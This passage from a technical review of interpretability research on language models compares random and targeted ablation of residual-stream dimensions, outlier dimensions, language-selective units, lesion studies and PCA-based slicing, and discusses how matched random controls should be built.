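A fixed mask removes the same dimensions at every token, while this form of dropout draws at random again for every token, block and entry. Suppose each of the 24 blocks in the smallest GPT-2 adds 1 to a certain dimension, for a total of 24. With dropout at p = 0.5, each addition becomes either 0 or 2. The total still averages 24, with a standard deviation of √24 ≈ 4.9, or 20%. The chance that all 24 additions become 0 is about 1 in 17 million. Mean ablation of the stream with the same p would, half the time, remove all the information the dimension carries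 about the text.

The noise is larger relative to the value if the additions partly cancel. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 4.9 in size, so the noise is as large as the value itself. Attention can average some of this noise away. For example, if a block averages the vectors of 16 tokens equally, noise that is independent across tokens shrinks to a quarter of its size. Averaging does not restore the dimensions removed by a fixed mask, because they are missing from all 16 vectors.

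Mean ablation also shrinks the part of the score that comes from the text, whereas rescaled dropout keeps each block's average contribution unchanged. A model that tolerates a dropout rate of 0.5 might therefore fail when half of its residual stream dimensions are fixed at their means.

### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can appear harmless because later parts of the network change their output in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model by replacing the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. The prompts asked for facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the logit of the model's original answer. Later feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered that logit, lowered it less.

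McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer itself had contributed. They had expected the opposite, because an ablation could also disrupt later layers that depended on the missing output. The model was trained without dropout, so networks can develop the ability to compensate for an ablated layer without random damage during training.

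Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

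The experiments covered seven models, from Pythia 160M to LLaMA 7B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but ablating heads in early layers tended to disrupt later components. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

The final normalisation may account for about 30% of the repair. Let S be its divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards. If the other components don't respond, the logit changes by

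(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the divisor falls so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which one head in Pythia 160M had the largest direct effects. The divisor fell for 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

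Randomly ablating embedding dimensions should cause the same rescaling, but later components may compensate less than they do for an ablated head. Ablating a head leaves the rest of the network intact, while a random mask also alters the input of every later component. If the mask is applied at every layer, it also erases part of their compensating output.

A researcher can measure how much later blocks repair the damage from an ablation by running the ablated model twice. In the first run, the outputs of all later blocks are fixed at their values from the unablated model, so only the direct damage remains. In the second, the later blocks run normally. If the second run does better, the later blocks have repaired some of the damage, and if it does worse, they have added to it.

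### Regions where small changes have little effect

The output may also stay the same because later layers are insensitive to small changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the residual vectors A and B that two prompts produced after the first layer. They replaced the last token's vector with A + α(B − A), raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps and measured how far the vector after the last layer moved.

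For unrelated prompts, the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them. It would have been a straight line if the network had responded in proportion to the change. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions. They measured the final vector directly, so a flat part means that the vector itself barely changed. A measure based only on which token ranks first could stay flat even while that token's probability fell.

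Janiak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Calculating how far random mean ablation moves a vector allows a comparison with this experiment. Let D be the vector's distance from the mean vector. Each dimension has a probability p of being set to its mean, so the average squared displacement is pD², and the typical distance moved is √p × D.

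| Ablation fraction | Typical distance moved |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10D |
| 0.10 | 0.32D |
| 0.25 | 0.50D |
| 0.50 | 0.71D |
| 0.90 | 0.95D |

Ablating even a small fraction of the dimensions moves the vector a long way. If the output jumped once the vector had moved by half of D, the flat part of the ablation curve would end at about p = 0.25. However, the distance to the edge of a stable region probably depends on the direction. Janiak and colleagues moved towards the vector of another real text, while most random directions don't lead towards any particular text. Random ablation may therefore move a vector further before the output changes.

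They also replaced only the last token's vector. Ablating every position would probably narrow the flat part.

### Which layer, and how many

Ablating at a later layer does more direct damage, because it removes more of the earlier blocks' output, but less indirect damage, because fewer blocks take the altered vector as input. Suppose the embedding and the 24 blocks of the smallest GPT-2 (two per layer) each contribute equally to the final score. Overwriting half the dimensions after layer 1 removes half of what the embedding and the first two blocks contributed. On average, this leaves 94% of the score if the later blocks' outputs don't change. The same ablation leaves 74% after layer 6 and 50% after layer 12. But the number of later blocks whose input is altered falls from 22 after layer 1 to none after layer 12.

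Experiments on whole layers suggest that the effect on later blocks can matter more when the damage is very early. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models and evaluated them on one million tokens. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. But intervening on the first layer was catastrophic, leaving the models with very uncertain predictions.

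Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Without it, later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training. They suggest that the middle layers are robust because the residual stream lets many short paths through the network contribute to the prediction, so no single path is essential. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, possibly because it was trained with dropout or because each of its layers holds fewer parameters.

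Morcos and colleagues likewise found that ablating units in the early layers of image classifiers did more damage than ablating units in later layers. But deleting a layer removes only what that layer adds to the residual stream, so the middle layers may be less robust to random mean ablation than to deletion.

Ablating the same dimensions after every layer is harsher than ablating them once, because it also erases what each later layer writes to them before the next layer can read it.

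Relative error can also grow when a block's output nearly cancels what is already in the stream. If the stream contains 14 and the block adds −13, the sum is 1. An error of 0.1 is less than 1% of the block's output but 10% of the sum. *Accuracy is not compatibility* (2026) found this in the first block of Evo 2, a language model for DNA, where a discrepancy from one low-precision matrix multiplication grew about 13-fold relative to the vector containing it.

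The study then tested whether the size of this discrepancy alone was enough to make the model fail. Adding the full discrepancy to the residual stream gave a loss of 1.25, but five random changes of the same size all gave losses of about 0.50, within the test's tolerance. These changes were random directions that affected all dimensions slightly, not random masks. The study also split the discrepancy into two perpendicular parts, which gave losses of 0.51 and 0.50 when added separately, compared with 1.25 together. If ablated dimensions can interact in this way, measuring the effect of each one separately won't predict when a random mask breaks the model.

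## Random dimensions compared with chosen ones

Random ablation measures how much removing typical dimensions harms a model. To learn whether a few particular dimensions matter more than the rest, researchers choose k dimensions by some rule, ablate them, and then ablate k random ones for comparison. Suppose ablating ten chosen dimensions lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 40%, while ablating ten random ones lowers it to 59.9%. The chosen dimensions then matter far more than typical ones. Without the random ablation, researchers couldn't tell whether removing any ten dimensions would have lowered accuracy as much.

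A matched random control ablates the same number of dimensions at the same layers and token positions, with the same replacement value. It also needs several random draws, because a single draw may be unrepresentative. Researchers should choose the dimensions on one set of texts and measure the damage on another. Otherwise some of the chosen dimensions will look important only by chance, much as the degrading dimensions of text encoders may have looked harmful by chance.

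A researcher can ablate each of 4,096 dimensions one at a time, so k = 1 requires no random sampling. Larger sets do require it, because there are already 8.4 million possible pairs.

### How random masks miss rare dimensions

Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions fails if it loses any one of six critical dimensions. A random mask with ablation fraction p misses all six with probability (1 − p)⁶.

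| Ablation fraction | Dimensions ablated | Chance of missing all six | Chance of removing all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41 | 94% | negligible |
| 0.05 | 205 | 74% | negligible |
| 0.10 | 410 | 53% | negligible |
| 0.25 | 1,024 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 0.50 | 2,048 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

An experiment with three masks at p = 0.01 has an 83% chance of never removing a critical dimension, and one with 20 masks still has a 30% chance. In those cases, the researcher would report that the model tolerates losing 1% of its dimensions, although losing one particular dimension is enough to break it.

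Averaging over masks can also mislead. If perplexity is 5 when a mask leaves the critical dimensions intact and 500 when it removes any of them, the mean at p = 0.01 is about 34, which no single mask produces, and the median is 5. Plotting each mask separately would show both outcomes.

Large masks are better than small ones at revealing indispensable dimensions. If each mask removes a random half of the dimensions, the chance that ten masks all leave a given dimension in place is 1 in 1,024. Takeshita and colleagues applied ten such masks to each of their six text encoders, and the scores stayed high and varied little. It is therefore very unlikely that any of the average scores depended on a single dimension.

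The last column of the table applies if the six dimensions are copies of one another and the model needs only one of them. A random mask covering half the dimensions then causes a failure only 1.6% of the time, whereas deliberately removing all six would always cause one. Random ablation can therefore fail to detect a small group of dimensions either because it misses the group or because it leaves part of it intact.

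### Outlier dimensions

The first candidates for critical dimensions were outliers. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that removing a tiny number of outlier dimensions made BERT and similar encoders much worse, while removing the same number of random ones did little harm. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) studied how to store the numbers in large models with fewer bits, which extreme values make difficult. Zeroing the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

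However, an extreme value doesn't always make a dimension important. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions. They split the cosine similarity of two tokens into each dimension's contribution. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77, so that one dimension held roughly 99% of the vector's squared length.

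Timkey and van Schijndel then zeroed the dimensions in each of the last four layers one at a time and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and across the models the dominant dimensions often mattered more than ordinary ones. But they found no close correspondence between a dimension's influence on similarity and its influence on the model's output.

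One possible reason why a value of 180 can be almost irrelevant is that softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If every token in the vocabulary has a weight of 0.1 on that dimension, the value adds 18 to every logit and the probabilities stay the same. A large shared value does affect cosine similarity, because it makes any two vectors look alike.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined what outlier dimensions do just before the readout. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words each and had them predict the first token of the next word. They pooled the absolute values of all final-layer dimensions over all passages and marked the top 1% as extreme. A dimension counted as an outlier if its median value over the passages was extreme. The researchers set the outlier dimensions to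 zero in one test and all the other dimensions to zero in another.

| Model | Outliers / all dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 / 5,120 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 / 4,096 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 / 4,096 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 / 5,120 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 / 5,120 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
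| OPT 13B | 4 / 5,120 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 / 3,584 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 / 5,120 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Zeroing an equal number of random dimensions, with ten draws per model, never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In six of the eight models, the chosen dimensions made up less than 1% of the total but accounted for between a tenth and two fifths of the accuracy. In Qwen, zeroing them also lowered the median probability of the correct token from about 25% to 4%.

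Most of these outliers make frequent words more likely. Without them, Pythia predicted 11,116 different tokens over the 50,000 passages instead of 7,504. With only the outliers left, it predicted only 195 different tokens, and "the" made up 15,272 of its predictions. Macocco and colleagues also found that in passages where Pythia predicted "States", correctly or not, the 36 outliers added about 5 to the logit of "the", which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by about 150. "States" still came first because the other 5,084 dimensions favoured it even more strongly.

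The researchers conclude that the outliers act like a constant bias towards common words, which the other dimensions have to outweigh when a rarer word fits better. Zeroing this constant lowers accuracy because it removes the bias, even though the constant contains no information about the text. Mean ablation would keep the constant and would probably do much less damage.

The outliers vary somewhat with the text, since a constant vector would always give the same prediction. But they contribute very little on their own. "The" and "a" together account for 7.5% of the correct answers, so the more common of the two accounts for at least 3.75%. A program that always predicted that word would be right more often than the outliers of Mistral, Llama and Qwen are in isolation.

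Three models didn't fit this explanation. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the logits of the tokens they favoured almost cancelled out, which explains why zeroing the outliers did so little harm. StableLM lost more accuracy than any other model, but it predicted fewer distinct tokens after the ablation rather than more. Its outliers must do something else, which Macocco and colleagues leave open.

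### Removing dimensions in order of importance

Researchers can rank all the dimensions and remove more and more of them, instead of comparing one chosen set with random sets. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, did this with the unembedding matrices of GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J. To remove a dimension, they set its weights to zero for all tokens, which has the same effect on the logits as zeroing that dimension in the normalised final vector.

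The main measure of damage was MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely two collections of texts resemble each other. Starting with the least important dimensions, 30% to 40% could be removed before the score comparing the damaged and intact models' texts fell below 0.80. Removing the most important dimensions first caused sharp damage from the beginning.

The 30% to 40% figure comes from removing dimensions in ascending order, not at random. In a model with six critical dimensions out of 4,096, a random order reaches the first of them after about 585 removals on average, or 14% of the total, while an ascending order leaves all six until last. Cho and colleagues used the reversed order as their control. A random control would have shown whether most dimensions are unimportant or whether the ascending order avoids a few critical ones.

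Their definition of importance also affects the interpretation. They first averaged each token's predicted probability over many texts. Then they used linear regression to predict the negative logarithm of that average from the token's output weights. Their derivation gives approximately

−log(average probability of token t) ≈ B − Σx̄ᵢuₜᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the average value of dimension i in the final vector, uₜᵢ is the token's weight on that dimension, and B is a constant. The regression slope for a dimension should therefore be close to −x̄ᵢ. Cho and colleagues used the absolute slope as the measure of importance. If the approximation holds, their ranking is largely a ranking of dimensions by the size of their average value. Starting at the top then removes the largest constant contributions first, much like zeroing the outliers in Pythia.

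The regression explained 86% to 89% of the variation between tokens in the three models. But it explains how often a model predicts each token overall, not how the model chooses a token in a particular context. One of the two damage measures has the same limitation, because it compares the probability distributions after averaging them over texts. If the intact model predicts "mat" for one text and "roof" for another, and the damaged model swaps them, both predictions are wrong but the average distribution is the same. MAUVE is more informative because the damaged model has to generate text, though it still compares whole collections of text instead of individual predictions.

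### Importance and size

In these results, ablating chosen dimensions may do more damage than ablating the same number of random ones simply because it changes the vector more. Suppose an outlier dimension has a mean of 10, an ordinary dimension has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Zeroing the outlier produces an average squared displacement of 10² + 1² = 101, compared with 1 for the ordinary dimension. Zeroing 36 such outliers therefore moves the vector as far as zeroing about 3,600 ordinary dimensions.

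A stricter control would draw random dimensions until their total displacement equalled that of the chosen ones. Mean ablation is simpler in this example because it gives every dimension the same expected displacement. If the outliers also vary more than the other dimensions, mean ablation still displaces them more, and the researcher still has to match the control by total displacement.

The massive activations in LLaMA2-13B support the objection most clearly. Sun and colleagues found that zeroing two of them ruined the model's predictions, but setting them to their means did no harm. All the measured damage therefore came from removing nearly constant values that later layers relied on, and these values stored almost no information about the particular text.

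The objection takes a different form for a final vector, because there are no later layers for an unnatural input to disrupt. Zeroing a dimension with a large average removes a fixed amount from each token's logit. If that amount is the same for every token, the predicted probabilities don't change. If it is larger for common words, the output loses information about general word frequency, which mean ablation preserves. This information describes the language but doesn't distinguish one text from another, so whether it counts as stored information depends on the question.

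Large values alone don't make a dimension important, though. OPT's four outliers were on average 29 standard deviations above the typical absolute value, far more than in any of the other seven models, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Macocco and colleagues found a similar case during Pythia's training. After 4,000 training steps, the model already had 38 outliers by the same criterion, but zeroing them lowered accuracy only from 31.1% to 30.7%. At the end of training, it had slightly fewer outliers, 36, but zeroing them lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%.

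A researcher can separate the effect of the dimensions' size from that of the information they carry by replacing the chosen and random dimensions with zeros and, separately, with their means. If ablating the chosen dimensions does more damage than ablating random ones only when zeros are used, the model mainly depends on their constant part. If it still does more damage with means, and a control that shifts the representation by the same amount doesn't, the chosen dimensions probably carry information about the text that isn't available elsewhere.

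### Units that respond to language

Researchers can also choose dimensions by what they respond to. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the human brain. They gave the models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 made-up words. They then compared each unit's activations on the two sets with a t-test and selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to made-up words.

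They recorded activations at the output of each transformer layer, after both its attention and feed-forward blocks, so a unit is one embedding dimension at one layer, not a feed-forward neuron. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 dimensions each, which gives 131,072 units. The top 1% contains about 1,311 of them, or an average of 41 per layer. Dimension 500 after layer 10 and dimension 500 after layer 11 count as two units, and the test may select one without the other.

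The researchers ablated a chosen set of between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models, then compared the results with ablating three random sets of the same size, drawn from the remaining units. They measured performance on tests of grammar and language understanding. At 0.125% (164 units in a model the size of Llama 3 8B), ablating the chosen units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, while ablating random ones lowered it by 0.1.

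At 1%, the difference was obvious in the generated text. Every intact model continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Llama 3.1 8B produced "of An O of An O of" after losing its language-selective units, but still gave the usual ending after losing random units. Of the five models with published continuations, only Gemma 2B changed its ending after random damage, to "jumped over the lazy lamb".

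This is stronger evidence for localisation than the outlier results in one respect, because the researchers chose the units for their response to language rather than the size of their values. A t-statistic divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, so multiplying all of a unit's values by 100 doesn't change it. But the test doesn't exclude large dimensions, so some of the chosen units may also be outliers, and a random 1% would contain few outliers.

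The random units are also spread more evenly across layers than the chosen ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew them from the whole model, while the language-selective units cluster in certain layers. If two thirds of the 1,311 units lay in eight of the 32 layers, each of those layers would lose an average of about 109 dimensions, compared with about 41 in a random draw. The residual stream carries values forward, so a dimension that responds to language after layer 20 probably does so after layer 21 too. The chosen ablation may therefore erase the same dimensions repeatedly, leaving later layers less chance to restore them.

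A better control would have the same number of units in each layer as the chosen set and repeat dimensions across layers in the same pattern. To build it, the researcher could randomly renumber the 4,096 dimensions once and apply that renumbering to the chosen set in every layer. If the set contained dimension 500 after layers 20, 21 and 22, the control might contain dimension 3,017 after the same three layers.

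Units selected for their response to one kind of text don't always matter. AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched for units that responded more to hard than to easy arithmetic, and for units that responded to stories about false beliefs. Ablating the arithmetic units affected performance on difficult mathematics questions more than random ablation did in only three of ten models. Ablating the false-belief units had the expected effect in four of ten. Because ablating selected units often did no more harm than ablating random ones, the consistent results for the language units are more convincing.

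Even so, the ablation may have affected more than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without these units can't understand its input, so it fails at every task given in words. The language test therefore identifies units the model needs, but doesn't establish that they process only language.

In another comparison from the same study, random units did almost as well as chosen ones. The researchers trained a regression to predict activity in the human language areas from a small share of the model's units. With 0.03% of the units, about 41 in Llama 3 8B, language-selective units gave significantly better predictions than random ones. With 1%, the difference was no longer significant on either of the two brain datasets. A newly trained regression could therefore recover much of the relevant information from many different subsets of units, even though the model itself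 depended on particular ones.

### Lesions to neurons, experts and weights

Two studies from 2026 compare aphasia, the loss of language abilities after a brain injury, with damage in language models. Both damage the blocks that write to the residual stream, not the embedding dimensions themselves.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) damaged feed-forward neurons in OLMo, a standard transformer. They also tested OLMoE, which replaces each feed-forward block with 64 smaller networks called experts and uses eight of them for each token. In this model they damaged whole experts. It has 16 layers, so the top 2% is about 20 experts.

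To choose their targets, they fine-tuned the models on speech from people with Broca's aphasia, which makes speech halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves it fluent but often meaningless. They ranked the neurons and experts by how much their weights contributed to learning this speech. Then, in the original models, they replaced the weights of the top 0.5% to 2% with random numbers.

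Both targeted and random lesions lowered scores on a written version of a clinical aphasia test, but targeted lesions always lowered them more. After a random 2% lesion, OLMoE still answered "How are you today?" normally, but after the lesion meant to produce Broca's aphasia, it answered only "Yes". The clinical threshold is a less informative comparison because the intact models scored 94.0 to 94.8 out of 100 and any score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, so losing just over one point was enough for a diagnosis.

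The ranking may partly select for size, as in the earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient and summed the absolute values over all of training, so large weights tend to rank higher. An expert also accumulates contributions only from tokens that the model sends to it, so the highest-ranked experts may include the most heavily used ones. Removing those would affect more tokens than removing random experts. A control could match experts by how often the model uses them.

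In OLMo, the lesions for the two kinds of aphasia soon gave similar scores. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that standard transformers distribute language functions over many neurons. The same generally important neurons may instead have ranked high in both rankings. In OLMoE, the two curves stayed further apart, which is better evidence that the lesions targeted different functions.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, used only random lesions and varied their location. In five models of about 1 billion parameters, they set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights to zero in one matrix of one layer at a time. This is much less selective than ablating a random dimension. If an output is the sum of 2,000 weighted inputs, zeroing half the weights removes about 1,000 terms and, on average, halves the output. No output disappears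 completely until they zero all the weights.

The location of the damage affected the kind of error more than the number of errors. After feed-forward lesions, 59.4% of responses had at least one symptom on a text-based aphasia scale, compared with 56.8% after attention lesions. Feed-forward lesions led more often to unclear or formulaic answers, while attention lesions had relatively more effect on fluency and word form. Lesions beyond about 70% of a model's depth had almost no effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, even removing a whole matrix from one layer produced no detectable symptoms.

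Because zeroing weights might create states that never occur in training, Roll and colleagues repeated the experiment with each weight replaced by its average, and found similar patterns. They still describe their lesions as a stress test, not a measurement of what a component normally does. They didn't study activations in the residual stream, so their results can't show how many embedding dimensions a model can lose. The results do show that equally random damage can have different effects in different places, so a matched control has to stay in the same layers and part of the network.

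### How dropout spreads importance

Training with dropout can make a network rely less on particular dimensions. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, studied small classifiers that took 50-dimensional word vectors as input. The tasks included identifying parts of speech, recognising names and predicting how common a word is. They zeroed one input dimension at a time and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer. With word2vec vectors, a few dimensions mattered much more than the rest. Importance was more evenly spread when the classifiers trained with dropout.

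The variance formula for dropout explains why. Suppose a linear score is the sum of contributions cᵢ and should equal a target value t. With the usual rescaling, dropout leaves the average score at s but adds random variation, so the expected squared error is

(s − t)² + p/(1 − p) × Σcᵢ²

Σcᵢ² is 100 if one dimension produces the whole score of 10, but 2 if 50 dimensions contribute 0.2 each. At p = 0.5, the second term of the error is therefore 50 times as large with one dimension as with 50. Training reduces the error by spreading the score over more dimensions, if those dimensions contain relevant information.

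Experiments with GloVe, another set of word vectors, show that a classifier may rely mainly on one dimension even when it doesn't have to. Dimension 31 dominated nearly every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the classifiers, dimension 26 became dominant instead. After they removed both and retrained again, importance spread over most of the remaining dimensions, and performance didn't drop. Both dimensions were correlated with word frequency, like the last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues found nine years later in far larger models.

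If Li and colleagues had only zeroed dimension 31 in the first classifier, that dimension would have looked essential, but retraining showed that the other dimensions contained enough information for the tasks. Ablating chosen dimensions shows what a trained network depends on, which may be a small part of what it could use.

The same distinction can reconcile this result with the finding by Nanda and colleagues that dropout made almost no difference to redundancy in image classifiers. They trained a new classifier on each random subset of the final representation, so they measured what the remaining entries contained, whereas Li and colleagues measured importance with the trained classifier kept fixed. Dropout may change how evenly a network uses its dimensions without much changing how redundant their contents are. But the word-vector classifiers had only 50 input dimensions and two intermediate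 layers, and the experiment doesn't show how strongly dropout would spread importance across the residual stream of a large language model.

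## Removing directions instead of coordinates

Because a rotation can spread a single direction over every dimension, ablating dimensions can't show whether information lies in only a few directions. Researchers therefore also remove directions. They take a vector u of length 1 along the direction and subtract the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

Here x · u is the sum of the products of matching entries.

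### When both coordinates matter but one direction is enough

Suppose a model with two dimensions judges film reviews. Its readout weights are (0.6, 0.8), and a positive score means the review is favourable. Both dimensions average zero over the reference texts, so mean and zero ablation are the same.

| What the researcher removes | Score of a favourable review, (11, −2) | Score of an unfavourable review, (5, −10) |
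|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | −5 |
| First dimension | −1.6 | −8 |
| Second dimension | 6.6 | 3 |
| Direction (0.8, −0.6) | 5 | −5 |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first dimension makes both reviews look unfavourable, and removing the second makes both look favourable. The model uses only the component along the direction (0.6, 0.8), but it needs both dimensions to compute that component.

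PCA, which Takeshita and colleagues applied to text embeddings, would not find that direction first. It multiplies the entries of each vector in pairs and averages the products over many vectors to form a matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average energy along one of them. Keeping the k directions with the most energy reproduces the vectors with the smallest squared error possible for k directions.

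But PCA ranks directions by variance, without using the readout. The two reviews lie at 5 and −5 along the useful direction and at 10 along the useless one. If other reviews have components of the same sizes, with signs that vary independently, the useless direction accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the variance. A researcher who kept only that direction would lose the score entirely, despite preserving most of the variance.

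### Deleting the directions with the least energy

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) used PCA to make language models narrower. They first rewrote the normalisation steps so that the network works equally well in rotated coordinates. Then they ran sample texts through the model, applied PCA to the vectors entering each block, and rotated the weight matrices so that the principal directions became coordinates. These steps did not change the model's output. Finally, they deleted the coordinates with the least energy, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

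The original plan was to use one rotation for the whole network, but the principal directions at different blocks didn't line up, so each block got its own rotation. An extra matrix in the residual connection converts between them. Even if a model can lose a quarter of its directions at every block, the directions it needs may differ from block to block.

The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles after slicing, without any retraining.

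| Model | Intact | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 10.12 | 10.27 | 10.66 | 11.33 | 15.39 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 6.64 | 8.12 | 17.17 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 4.88 | 5.21 | 5.81 | 6.99 | 13.71 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.25 | 5.05 | 8.86 |

After losing 25% of their directions, OPT 66B kept 99% of its average score on five multiple-choice tests, LLaMA-2 70B kept 96%, and Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters, kept 87%. Guessing would score about 35% on these tests, and the three models kept 97%, 93% and 74% of the part of their scores above that level.

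Those results came from running PCA on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. Running it on Wikipedia articles instead left LLaMA-2 70B with only 91% of its score and Phi-2 with only 75%. Directions with little energy in those articles can evidently matter for answering questions, so a direction is unused only relative to a particular set of texts.

Energy is also an imperfect guide to importance. Ashkboos and colleagues deleted a fixed share of the energy at each block instead of a fixed share of the directions. This improved perplexity in the four OPT models they tested but worsened it in all three LLaMA-2 models. Perplexity in the 7B version rose from 6.84 to 7.63, even though the procedure removed slightly less of the network. They found that LLaMA-2 has no components that hold much more information than the rest, which makes it harder to slice.

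Ashkboos and colleagues had intended to compare SliceGPT with deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norm, without rotation, but perplexity rose into the thousands after they removed just a few. The deleted coordinates may not have been typical, because small weights may belong to dimensions with very large values. Zeroing two such values in LLaMA2-13B was enough to cause similar damage in an experiment by Sun and colleagues. SliceGPT avoids this problem because its PCA doesn't subtract the mean, so a large constant counts as energy and is kept. The SliceGPT paper compares the method with SparseGPT, which sets individual weights to zero. A comparison with random directions would have shown how much choosing low-energy directions helps.

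### Does width determine performance?

Xu, Alazraki and Mandic (2025), in *How can representation dimension dominate structurally pruned LLMs?*, looked for a formula that predicts the damage from slicing. They applied SliceGPT to Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini and proposed

ln(PPL₀) / ln(PPL) = 1 − s

where PPL₀ is the original perplexity, PPL the perplexity after slicing and s the share of directions deleted. Deleting half the directions would therefore square the perplexity. The measurements lay close to a straight line, and one fit had a slope of −1.08 and an intercept of 0.96, near the predicted −1 and 1.

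The formula is best read as a description of two models, because it doesn't hold for the older models in the table. For LLaMA-2 7B at s = 0.5, it predicts a perplexity of 30, but the measured value is 17. For OPT 13B, it predicts 102, but the measured value is 15. The derivation is also unsound. It assumes that the entropy of the vectors shrinks in proportion to their width and that perplexity grows exponentially with entropy. Together, these assumptions imply that perplexity would fall after slicing.

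Xu and colleagues' fit was less close for accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of relative performance fell by about 2.14 for each unit of s. Removing a quarter of the directions therefore gives a relative performance of about 0.61. Width clearly affects performance in this model, but the size of the effect differs between models, so the number of directions alone can't determine performance.

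### Pruning at random

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning* that random pruning is a surprisingly effective baseline at low pruning ratios, although researchers usually look for the least important parts to remove. They studied structured pruning, which deletes whole units instead of scattered weights, and the units they name are neurons, not embedding dimensions. Their own method, which combines random groups of neurons with a measure of activation size, performed comparably to gradient-based methods and ran up to 50 times faster.

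*DRPruning* (2024) reports a related result for a method that learns what to prune. The method's decisions varied considerably, especially in the feed-forward blocks, but perplexity didn't differ significantly. The paper suggests that the model's parameters are interchangeable. Both results fit a network with many replaceable neurons, but they don't show that the dimensions of its residual stream are replaceable, because deleting a neuron leaves every dimension in place.

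### How many directions one text needs

SliceGPT looks for directions that matter little across many texts, but a single text might need far fewer directions than many texts do together. In the LessWrong post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B. Tailcalled pooled one text's vectors from all tokens and all 32 layers, ranked their directions by energy, and allowed each layer to write only along the top n. Tailcalled then searched for the smallest n at which the model predicted the text as well as before.

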